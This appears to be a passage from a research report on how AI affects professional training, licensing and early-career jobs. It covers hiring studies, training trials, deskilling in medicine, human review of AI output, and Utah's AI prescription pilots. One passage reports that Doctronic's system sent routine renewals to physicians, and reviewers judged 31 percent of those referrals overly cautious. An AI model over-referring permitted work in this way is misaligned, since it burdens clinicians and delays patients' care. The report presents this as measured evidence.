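In September 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, which greatly expanded what agents could do. Over the next six months, the number of new job ads grew 4.73 percent less at companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. There had been no significant difference before the release. The gap was 4.54 percent for jobs below senior level and statistically insignificant for senior jobs.

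Share prices measure exposure only indirectly, since a company's shares may rise and fall with AI use for reasons unrelated to its staffing. The more exposed companies did later mention AI agents more often in their official filings, but only by about 1.4 percentage points. Job ads are also an indirect measure of hiring. Still, the study covers a period that the Danish records miss. Agents accounted for 8.5 percent of the text that OpenRouter's models processed in September 2025 and 76.8 percent a year later, so the main way people used these models changed within the length of a one-year master's degree.

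*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a broader estimate from RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, roughly 1.5 million fewer than it would have if employment had continued along its 2005–2019 path. Most of these missing jobs were never created, but white-collar employment has also fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

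The estimate therefore depends on whether the old trend would have continued without AI. The researchers say that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Weak demand for white-collar services is a less likely cause. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), output in the main white-collar sectors kept growing as their employment fell. Firms could have kept output growing by using AI or by managing without staff they had never needed.

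The same report also covers entry-level job ads, which are more directly relevant to trainees. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job ads in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average. The share hardly changed across the broader economy.

### Comparing licensed and unlicensed occupations

These studies mainly compare workers by AI exposure, age and education, and their headline results do not separate licensed occupations from unlicensed ones. The sector figures are a poor substitute because they combine the two groups. Hospital employment, for example, includes billing clerks as well as nurses.

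Licensing could protect the jobs of senior staff while leaving juniors as exposed as anyone else. The law reserves certain work for people, but it usually reserves the final responsibility, such as signing an audit report, for someone who is already licensed. This does not protect the trainee who prepared the figures.

Researchers could test whether licensing protects young workers from AI by matching licensed and unlicensed occupations with similar AI exposure and comparing how young and experienced workers fared in each. Suppose young employment fell 15 percentage points behind experienced employment in the unlicensed occupations but only 5 points behind in the licensed ones. Licensing would appear to have reduced the gap by 10 points. But if, among occupations with low exposure, young workers also did 4 points better in licensed occupations than in unlicensed ones, only 6 of the 10 points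 could reflect protection from AI.

The researchers would have to classify people by occupation rather than by whether they hold a license. Trainee accountants often have no license yet, so counting them as unlicensed would hide the effect on trainees, who matter most here. The researchers would also need an exposure score that excludes legal barriers. Dominski and colleagues' score falls when a task requires legal authority, so it already reflects licensing. Occupations that only some states license could provide a further test, because the work is similar on both sides of a state border.

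### Supervised practice in accounting

In most US states, CPA candidates must complete about a year of relevant work, often defined as 2,000 hours, and have a licensed CPA verify it. A university can change its courses without an employer's help, but it can't provide this year of work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 candidates a year are ready to start and employers have 1,000 trainee posts. If employers cut the posts to 800, 200 candidates are waiting after the first year. If none give up, 600 are waiting after three years, and a new candidate at the back of the line waits about nine months. That wait adds to the profession's lead time. Reforming the curriculum faster would not shorten the wait, and a shorter degree would only make candidates start waiting sooner.

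Replacing study with experience can make the shortage worse. The newer route to a CPA license generally requires two years of experience instead of one. If supervisors can take 800 trainees at a time, lengthening the requirement from one year to two cuts the number who can finish each year from 800 to 400.

The available hiring data do not show whether accounting has reached this point. In the American sector that includes accounting firms, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen more than 20 points behind by 2024, but that figure also covers banks, software companies and many other employers. The Danish study found no significant effect on accountants who used chatbots. Neither source includes a count of trainee posts. CPA candidates can also gain experience in government or in a company's finance department, so they would still have some options if the large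 accounting firms cut trainee posts.

The entry-level jobs that remain may be harder to get. In *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that PwC, one of the largest accounting firms, found that employers now expect more of entry-level hires. A candidate could then need experience to get the job that is supposed to provide it. Those who do get a job may also learn less from it. A trainee could complete 2,000 required hours while AI does most of the reconciliations that trainees used to learn from, and a state board that checked only the total hours would not detect this.

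A shortage of junior posts has different effects in other professions. In medicine, the number of residency places already limits how many people can qualify. Nursing students complete their required clinical hours before they graduate, and most American states license lawyers without requiring supervised practice. A newly licensed lawyer who can't find a job at a firm can therefore open her own office, with no senior colleague to check her work.

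## Experiments on short training programs and on learning with AI

Study is often the longest part of a profession's lead time. Schools could shorten it by moving some material into short courses, or by no longer teaching tasks that AI can now do. Randomized trials offer evidence on both ideas.

### Short courses built with employers

Sectoral training programs prepare people for jobs in one industry, such as IT or health care, through courses that community organizations plan with local employers. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four American evaluations of eight programs, with 6,465 applicants in total, most of them low-income adults without a college degree. Researchers randomly chose which eligible applicants to offer a place, then compared the earnings of everyone who got an offer with those of everyone who did not.

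| Evaluation | Length of training | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study (3 programs) | 2 to about 20 weeks, where reported | 29% | – |
| WorkAdvance (4 providers) | 2 to 32 weeks | 14% | 12% in year 6 |
| Year Up | 1 year, half of it an internship | 38% | 34% in year 5 |
| Project Quest | 1 to 3 years | Slightly negative | 15% in year 11 |

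The lasting gains came mostly from better-paid jobs rather than higher employment. Per Scholas, an IT training provider in New York, raised participants' earnings by $28,661 over five years at a net cost of $4,459 per participant. St. Nick's Alliance, which trained people for pest control and environmental cleanup, had little effect on earnings, probably because those industries paid about the same as the jobs its applicants could get without the training.

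Per Scholas took part in two of the evaluations, about eight years apart. In the first, it taught computer repair and refurbishment, and second-year earnings rose by 35 percent. In the second, it taught a wider range of IT skills, and second-year earnings rose by 26 percent. A short program can evidently replace much of its content between cohorts and remain useful.

These programs screened applicants before the random draw. Depending on the provider, applicants needed sixth- to tenth-grade reading and math or a high school diploma, and they had to attend interviews and sessions that probably discouraged the less motivated. The results are therefore reliable for people who passed the screening but are weak evidence about anyone else.

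Attempts to extend the approach have had mixed results. Year Up expanded to many cities and still produced large gains in a trial with more than 2,500 people. A manufacturing program in Illinois raised earnings by 28 percent. But three newer health care programs, with six- to eight-month courses, produced no detectable gain within three years. Katz and colleagues point out that people in these three programs got hardly any more training than the control group, and that the programs seem to have aimed at lower-paid jobs. A much larger program could also push other job seekers out of the same positions, an effect these trials can't detect.

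### What does not carry over to licensed professions

None of these trials compared a short course with a longer one for the same job. People in the control groups got whatever training they could find elsewhere, or none. The results show that 15 weeks of good training can beat the usual alternatives for a low-wage worker, but not that it can replace a year of a nursing degree. Project Quest, the program closest to a licensed profession, supported students through community college courses in health care, including nursing. It was also the slowest to show results, with no statistically significant effect on earnings until the fourth year.

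The trials also measured earnings, which reflect a worker's value to an employer. An employer usually notices when an IT technician sets up a laptop badly, and pays for the repair, but a patient harmed by a nurse's dosing error may never learn the cause. A shorter course that raised graduates' pay while increasing such errors would look like a success in a trial that measured only pay. The surgeons who learned keyhole gallbladder removal in weekend courses injured far more of their first patients than their later ones, even though they were already qualified.

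A trial could measure mistakes directly, but it would have to be large because serious mistakes are rare. Suppose nurses from the long program seriously harm 1 patient in 1,000, and nurses from the short program harm 2 in 1,000. Researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, and more if a few nurses caused most of the harm.

Evidence on lasting effects also takes years to gather. WorkAdvance enrolled its participants between 2011 and 2013, and its six-year results came out in 2020. A licensing board that waited that long to judge a course on a particular AI tool would probably get the results after the tool had fallen out of use. The two Per Scholas trials suggest that the board could still learn whether a way of organizing short courses works.

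### Practice with AI, tests without it

If students let AI do the work, they may finish a course without learning what it was supposed to teach. To measure this, researchers let students practice with AI and then test them without it.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind. Nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school took part in fall 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practiced math with an ordinary chatbot, another with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, and a third without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than the group without AI, but scored 17 percent worse on the test. Students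 with the tutoring version solved 127 percent more practice problems than the group without AI and did as well as that group on the test.

The tutoring version therefore removed the harm but added no learning, even though its users had solved more than twice as many practice problems. A teacher who judged either chatbot by students' practice work would have been badly misled. The students also overestimated their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

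Later trials have been more favorable. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a short test right afterward and 3.9 points higher a week later, both times without AI. Across 14 other experiments that Contractor and Reyes compared, AI raised learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, so the Turkish students' loss is not typical.

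How students use AI seems to matter more than whether they have it. Those who mainly asked for explanations kept most of their advantage a week later. Those who had AI write for them handed in much better first essays but did no better than the control group on a second essay they had to write alone. This comparison is weak because students chose how to use the AI, and only 9 percent of AI users, probably fewer than ten people, relied on it purely to do the work.

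Trials that randomly chose which learners to steer toward explanations, hints or their own notes provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six such trials, and the steering raised later test scores in four. In the fifth, learners who used a structured tutor learned no more than those who used plain ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not improve their exam results.

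In the largest trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors design AI tools for their own classes, such as coaches that ask questions or simulated clients for students to interview. The trial included 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and math, and randomly assigned each class to start at once or wait a term. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59 standard deviations.

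The trial can't show which tools worked. Instructors who spend weeks designing an AI coach may also rethink their explanations, and part of the gain could come from that. But the combined effect is what matters to a school that wants to improve a course.

AI can also help a human tutor. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of a model adapted for teaching, with 165 pupils in five British schools. Pupils who had its help solved 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, while those who had human tutors alone solved 60.7 percent. The trial was small and the companies that make the tool ran it, so it needs independent replication.

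A further complication is that Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same study time, whereas a student at home can stop as soon as the chatbot has finished the assignment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an observational study of millions of interactions on a commercial math platform, found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. In a Chinese study that Contractor and Reyes describe, AI users who spent as long on their homework as other students did equally well on exams, and the losses were concentrated among those who finished fastest.

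Contractor and Reyes also describe two studies of working adults, which come closer to professional training. Software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library later did substantially worse on a test without it. Senior patent lawyers who had worked with an AI drafting assistant later drafted better on their own, while junior ones did not improve. Perhaps people need some command of a skill before they can learn more of it from AI. If so, schools should have students write their first briefs or care plans without AI and introduce it later in the course.

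### Experienced doctors working without AI

Professionals may lose a skill when AI takes over part of the work. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them, at four Polish centers that introduced AI software in late 2021. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The difference of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due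 to chance alone.

However, this was an observational study, and the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to examine nearly twice as many patients. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study lacks data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. She also suspects that the two groups of patients still differed, although the researchers adjusted for several differences.

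The result is harder to interpret because, even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients in the second period, less than before they had any AI. That could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas, that the examinations were more rushed, or that the doctors had lost enough skill to cancel out the software's help. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed.

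In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination. They recommended regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. The Polish researchers replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and they called for proper trials.

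By contrast, a longer Japanese study found no decline in doctors' work without AI, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). The study followed doctors for three years, with more than 4,700 matched cases, and those who had been good at finding adenomas became even better. But it covered a single center, and the software's developers were among the researchers. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, adds that doctors working without AI found more large adenomas, and found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths. Doctors might also have seen sicker patients when working without AI, since the study did not assign AI use at random.

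Together these studies make loss of skill a reasonable concern, but they don't establish how common it is or how long it lasts. Researchers could settle much of this within a year or two by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the software, then testing both groups unaided on the same recorded examinations.

### Whether checking AI requires the skill itself

Even if AI always did the routine work, many teachers would keep the old skills in the curriculum so that graduates can supervise it. The argument has four premises:

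1. AI sometimes makes mistakes that matter.
2. A person has to catch them case by case.
3. People can catch them only if they could do the task themselves.
4. People learn to do the task only by practicing it without AI.

The first premise is true of current systems. The fourth is too strong, since some students learn more with an AI tutor, but the trials suggest that students must do much of the work themselves. Most of the disagreement is about the second and third.

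Whether the third premise holds depends on the task. A paralegal who couldn't write a brief can still look up whether a case cited in it exists. A doctor can look again at a spot the software has marked. It's much harder to notice that a discharge summary leaves something out, or that a fluent diagnosis is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of doctors working with AI, argues that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

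In an experiment Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced got 20 percent right and the most experienced 46 percent. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these images wrong. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a real product would have, so the size of the effect in a clinic is unknown.

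Courses about AI may not solve this. In another trial, all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, and wrong advice from a chatbot still made their reasoning worse. Because the trial had no untrained group, it can't show whether they would have done worse without the course.

The second premise fails when mistakes are visible only across many cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Even a skilled doctor who sees one alert at a time can't discover this, because it requires comparing the warnings with what later happened to the patients.

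### Whether human review improves the result

The table shows results from three randomized trials in Sánchez's review. In each, one group of doctors worked with AI and the other without it.

| Task | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography: cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 | Not tested |
| Colonoscopy: patients with an adenoma found | 40.4% | 54.8% | Not tested |
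| Diagnosis of written cases: median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |

The mammography trial, with nearly 106,000 Swedish women, is the best evidence that people and AI can work well together. AI support cut the reading workload by 44 percent, and no more cancers were found between screenings than with the usual two human readers. The colonoscopy result is less consistent across hospitals, and a study at Zhou's own hospital found no improvement from the software. Neither the mammography nor the colonoscopy trial shows how much the human added, because neither tested the AI alone.

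In the diagnosis trial, access to GPT-4 hardly helped the 50 physicians, although the model did much better by itself. The physicians consulted the model as they liked rather than reviewing a finished answer, and some may have asked poor questions or dismissed good suggestions. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and stronger models make fewer mistakes for a reviewer to correct.

Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its mistakes that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then

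*accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c*

Review helps only if the corrected mistakes outnumber the spoiled answers. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 cases and the reviewer corrects half its mistakes.

| AI accuracy | Mistakes corrected | Correct answers the reviewer can spoil before review does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 of 100 | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |
| 99% | 5 of 10 | 5 of 990 (0.5%) |

As the AI improves, a reviewer whose skill stays the same can go from improving results to making them worse. A profession that requires a person to approve every case would then get worse results while still paying for years of training.

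This calculation treats all mistakes as equal. If the five corrected mistakes would have been fatal and the twenty spoiled answers led only to unnecessary blood tests, review would still be worthwhile. A hospital could also have people review only the cases where the AI is uncertain or a mistake would be especially dangerous. Measuring *a* also requires someone to establish the right answers independently. A profession with very reliable AI might therefore need fewer people who can do the task unaided, but those it kept would have to be very good at it.

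An exam that only asks candidates to find errors in AI work measures only *c*. To measure *f* as well, it must include correct work and penalize candidates who reject it. Otherwise, a candidate who rejected everything would get a perfect score. If students who had practiced the task unaided did no better on such an exam than students who had practiced only checking, the school would have good reason to cut the unaided practice. The exceptions would be if graduates need the skill when the AI is unavailable or if later courses build on it.

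Dropping a skill gradually is safer, as with cuts in radiology training, because a school can stop teaching it within a year but needs the full lead time to produce graduates who have it again.

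## Studies of licensing, relicensing and new technology

A profession that relies on people to check AI's work usually chooses those people by license. This makes sense only if licensing keeps out people who would do the job badly and license holders stay competent as the work changes. Economists have measured how entry requirements affect quality in many occupations, but evidence on whether license holders stay competent comes mostly from medicine.

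### Midwives in the early twentieth century

The clearest evidence that licensing can save lives comes from childbirth. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied the years 1900 to 1940, when 22 American states required midwives to be licensed. They compared changes in maternal deaths in states that introduced the requirement with changes elsewhere in the same years.

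Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent. At the average rate of 648 deaths per 100,000 births, that is about 47 fewer deaths. Before the First World War, midwives attended only about 40 percent of births. If the laws helped only the mothers that midwives attended, and those mothers had previously died at the average rate, deaths among them fell by about 18 percent:

*7.3% / 0.40 ≈ 18%*

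States might have passed these licensing laws when hygiene was improving anyway. To check, Anderson and colleagues looked at deaths from sepsis and tetanus unrelated to childbirth. Better general hygiene should have reduced these deaths too, but they did not fall when states passed the laws.

Several circumstances made a large effect likely. Most women gave birth at home with a single attendant, who was wholly responsible for the outcome. The leading cause of death was an infection that attendants could carry from one mother to the next, so even a simple rule about cleanliness could help. Cleanliness is also a skill that is unlikely to become outdated. Mississippi judged applicants by their character, cleanliness and intelligence, without an exam, while California required training at a recognized school and a state exam.

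Physicians campaigned for restrictions on midwives, although studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors died at higher rates than those attended by trained midwives. A rule that a profession promotes out of self-interest can evidently still benefit the public.

In recent decades, midwife licensing has given families more choice instead of driving providers out. Using birth records from 1989 to 2021, Kiser found that home births rose by 20 to 30 percent when states began to license midwives who are not nurses, but found little evidence of any change in the health of mothers or infants.

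### Occupations that only some states license

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) compared the same occupations across states with different licensing rules. Dental assistants, for example, needed a license in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. Licensing an occupation raised wages by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent, but it cut employment by 29 percent, so total hours worked fell by about 27 percent.

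Licensing added about 0.4 years of schooling on average. It delayed young workers' entry into the occupation by much more, so counting only the extra coursework would understate how much a license adds to lead time.

Kleiner and Soltas estimate that when a license raised the price of a service by $10, customers valued the service about $8 more. Higher pay covered about 60 percent of what the required training cost workers. Licensing reduced an occupation's total benefit to workers and customers by about 12 percent, and workers bore 70 percent of that loss.

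The main estimates don't cover physicians and lawyers, because every state licenses them, leaving no unlicensed group for comparison. But the more states that license an occupation, the more licensing raised customers' valuation of the work. If that pattern continued to universally licensed occupations, their customers would value the work 50 percent more because of the license, enough to make licensing worthwhile. This is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

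The method also estimates quality from what customers are willing to pay, so it leaves out harm to bystanders and any quality that customers fail to recognize. For example, a homeowner who underestimates the risk of fire may be unwilling to pay extra for a licensed electrician.

### What online customers look at

Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied such choices using data on more than a million requests for home repairs on a website where professionals bid for the work. A professional could upload proof of a license, but the site typically took about six days to verify it before displaying a badge. The researchers compared hiring just before and just after the badge appeared, so the professional was the same and only the customer's information had changed.

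The license badge made no detectable difference to a professional's chance of getting hired, but a first customer review raised it immediately. In a separate survey of people who had recently paid for home improvements, fewer than 1 percent listed a license among their top three reasons for choosing someone, and only 61 percent were sure that the person they hired had one. Some customers may have assumed that every professional was licensed.

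In states with stricter licensing rules, customers received fewer bids and paid higher prices, but they did not give higher ratings and were no more likely to use the site again. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that ratings don't capture very rare mistakes or dangers that customers can't see. A customer may give an electrician five stars years before a bad connection starts a fire. In the published version of the study, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) also report some evidence that customers treat reviews and licenses as substitutes.

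### Why the results differ by occupation

The table lists other studies that Anderson and colleagues or Farronato and colleagues summarize.

| Rule | Effect on quality | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter licensing of dentists | Air Force recruits' teeth were no healthier | Higher prices for basic services |
| Physicians must supervise nurse-midwives | No difference in birth weight or birth injuries | More cesarean sections |
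| Nurse practitioners may not prescribe controlled drugs | No difference in infant deaths | Higher prices for children's checkups |
| Regulation of child care centers | Higher quality | Fewer centers |
| Stricter licensing of teachers | Higher quality, mainly in high-income areas | – |

Much of a new licensing rule's effect depends on what the rules were before. Anyone could work as a midwife before the early midwifery laws, so a basic requirement could exclude the most dangerous people. Dentists already needed years of training, so a stricter rule mostly excluded people who would have been adequate dentists.

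It also matters whether customers can judge the work. Reviews are a reasonable guide to house painters, but a woman in labor in 1910 could not tell whether her attendant's hands carried an infection. Some customers also respond to higher prices by going without or doing the job themselves. If a strict rule leads more people to do their own wiring, total harm can rise even though licensed electricians improve.

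A profession considering an extra AI requirement for new entrants is more like the dentists than the midwives, because its members already need a license. On this evidence, the requirement would probably raise costs, and the profession should not assume it would make patients or clients safer.

### Whether license holders stay current

Most licensed professions test people once. After that, a nurse or lawyer can usually renew her license for the rest of her career by paying a fee and, in many states, completing some continuing education.

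Experience alone doesn't seem to keep physicians up to date. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of how the quality of care varies with a physician's age or years in practice. In 32 of them, more experienced physicians did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some. Only two found that quality rose steadily with experience on any measure. Choudhry and colleagues suggest that physicians learn their methods in training and may not update them regularly.

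Older physicians may have done worse than younger ones in these studies because medical knowledge goes out of date, but there are other explanations. Most of the studies compared older and younger physicians at the same time, so the younger ones may have had better training from the start. Many also measured knowledge or adherence to guidelines, which matters less than whether patients recovered.

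Repeating the exam is the obvious remedy, and a rule change at the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) made it possible to study the effect. ABIM certifies internists, the physicians who treat adults for a wide range of illnesses. Certificates issued before 1990 lasted for life, and later ones expired after ten years. Internists can legally practice without certification, although many hospitals and insurers expect it.

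Two studies in 2014 used this change. Gray and colleagues compared internists certified in 1991, who had to recertify, with internists certified in 1989, who did not. After the requirement took effect, the two groups' Medicare patients did not differ in how often they went to the hospital for conditions that good outpatient care can usually control. The cost of care grew by about $167 a year, or 2.5 percent, less for patients of the internists who had to recertify. Several of the researchers worked for ABIM. Hayes and colleagues studied 105 internists at four veterans' medical centers and found no significant differences between those who had to recertify and those who did not on ten measures of care, such as blood pressure control.

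These results are discouraging for exams every ten years, but they do not rule out a benefit from more frequent testing. The veterans' centers also tracked quality closely, which may have kept internists with lifetime certificates up to date.

Several medical boards have since moved to short, frequent assessments. In 2016 the American Board of Anesthesiology replaced its ten-year exam with 30 questions every three months, each with a one-minute limit and an explanation afterward. The American Board of Internal Medicine introduced a similar option in 2022. A board can add a question about a new drug warning within months, whereas a physician who has just passed a ten-year exam might not be tested on it for a decade.

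Evidence that this improves care is still weak. Yan Zhou, Huaping Sun and colleagues (2019) found that anesthesiologists who had not signed up for the quarterly questions were about three times as likely to have had action taken against their licenses. But physicians who ignore the board's requirements may be careless in other ways, so the questions may not explain the difference.

Continuing education has better evidence. Forsetlund and colleagues (2021) pooled trials of meetings and workshops for health professionals. Compared with no training, the courses raised compliance with recommended practice by about 7 percentage points and improved patient outcomes by less. These courses were usually designed to change a particular practice, but where a licensing rule only counts hours, professionals can spend them on subjects they already know well.

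### How licensing affects the use of new tools

State laws reserve certain tasks, such as prescribing, for license holders, so a company can't legally sell software that performs them on its own. Other rules allow the software but require a licensed person to approve the result. Payment rules can have the same effect. In radiology, they require a physician to do the final reading. Professionals who may be liable for a tool's mistakes also have a reason to check its output carefully or avoid using it.

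Suppose a physician's review of a routine prescription renewal costs $20, and software could do the whole job for $2. If the law requires her approval and the software halves the time she needs, the renewal costs $12, which is $10 for her time and $2 for the software. The clinic saves 40 percent instead of 90, which may be too little to justify installing the software.

Critics argue that such rules keep useful tools from patients. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) favors supervised trials because they show which steps protect patients and which only add delay. Delay can be dangerous. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of the AI company Doctronic, attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medication. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in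 Utah*, he blames about 30 percent of the problem on obstacles to getting a prescription. But those obstacles include drug prices, which faster renewals would not lower.

Defenders of the rules want an identifiable person to be responsible for each decision. A physician who approves a dangerous renewal can lose her license, and the patient knows whom to sue. A licensed person may also notice things the software can't detect. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist, unlike Doctronic's system, can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

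This argument is strongest where the licensed person examines each case. If she approves hundreds of renewals an hour, the patient still has someone to sue but gets little protection from her skill. A state could also make the company pay for mistakes directly.

Nobody seems to have estimated how much licensing slows the adoption of AI. The closest evidence comes from the nursing rules in the table, which reserved tasks for physicians and raised prices or the number of cesarean sections without measurably improving health. Nurses are also licensed, though, so a trained person would still have been in charge without those rules. Researchers could estimate this more directly by comparing how quickly clinics adopt the same AI tool in states that have and have not waived their licensing rules.

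AI can also move a task from one licensed occupation to another. A Utah project is testing whether dental hygienists with an AI tool can make certain diagnoses without a dentist (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Hygienists typically train for about three years and dentists for about eight. If the project succeeds, the state could train people to make those diagnoses in much less time without shortening either degree.

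### Utah's AI prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah announced the country's first state-approved program that lets an AI system take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions (Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026)). Patients answer a Doctronic chatbot's questions about their medical history, and the system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. The program covers about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and dose changes.

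The legal basis is what Utah calls a regulatory sandbox. The state's AI office can set aside a rule for one company and one product if the agency that regulates the field also agrees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the limit at 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions. In Doctronic's case, the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct as long as the company keeps to its contract (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026)).

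During the first phase, a physician has to approve every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases in the first five months. The first physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, and either the first or a second physician agreed with 97 percent. The system referred the remaining cases to a physician, and reviewers considered 31 percent of those referrals overly cautious.

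For every 1,000 requests, this works out to 720 recommended renewals, including about 22 that neither physician approved. About 87 of the 280 referrals were unnecessary. These figures measure agreement with physicians who worked for Doctronic, so they do not show how often the system or the physicians were right. The sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

Utah originally planned to let Doctronic move to the second phase, with physicians checking only a sample of cases, after 250 prescriptions in total. It later raised the requirement to 250 in each group of drugs. That is still few for detecting rare harm. If the system made a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78 percent chance of seeing none in 250:

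*0.999^250 ≈ 0.78*

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that, about three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), whose physicians normally oversee prescribing, objected that the state had not told it about the agreement beforehand and called for the program's suspension. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). In its reply, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) criticized the board for acting outside its public meetings but promised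 to involve it more. The AI office and the board now have a joint working group, and the state has removed two drugs from the program, including one for irregular heartbeats.

Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state. Doctronic was still in the first phase about seven months after the launch. By then Utah had also authorized Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric medication and must hand the patient over to a clinician if they show signs of suicidal thoughts or mania, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

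That October, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three more pilots that could eventually provide care without human review. In one, run by Nolla Health, the AI can go beyond renewals and issue a patient's first prescription for mild or moderate acne. It can choose only among approved creams and other topical treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily once issued. Later reviews are weekly and cover only a sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The pilot ends on October 5, 2027. The other two, for prescription renewals and pelvic floor therapy, had not begun by early October 2026.

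Every prescription in these programs is issued under a human physician's license, and the companies must carry insurance or cover claims themselves. Utah therefore says it has not licensed any AI company to practice medicine. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that the state had crossed a threshold by "giving something that is not human a medical license". Utah is right about the law, but once a physician sees only a sample of cases, the AI does the licensed work in most of them.

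State waivers also can't remove federal requirements. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA told Perrone in July that it had not authorized any AI chatbot.

### Proposals to license AI systems

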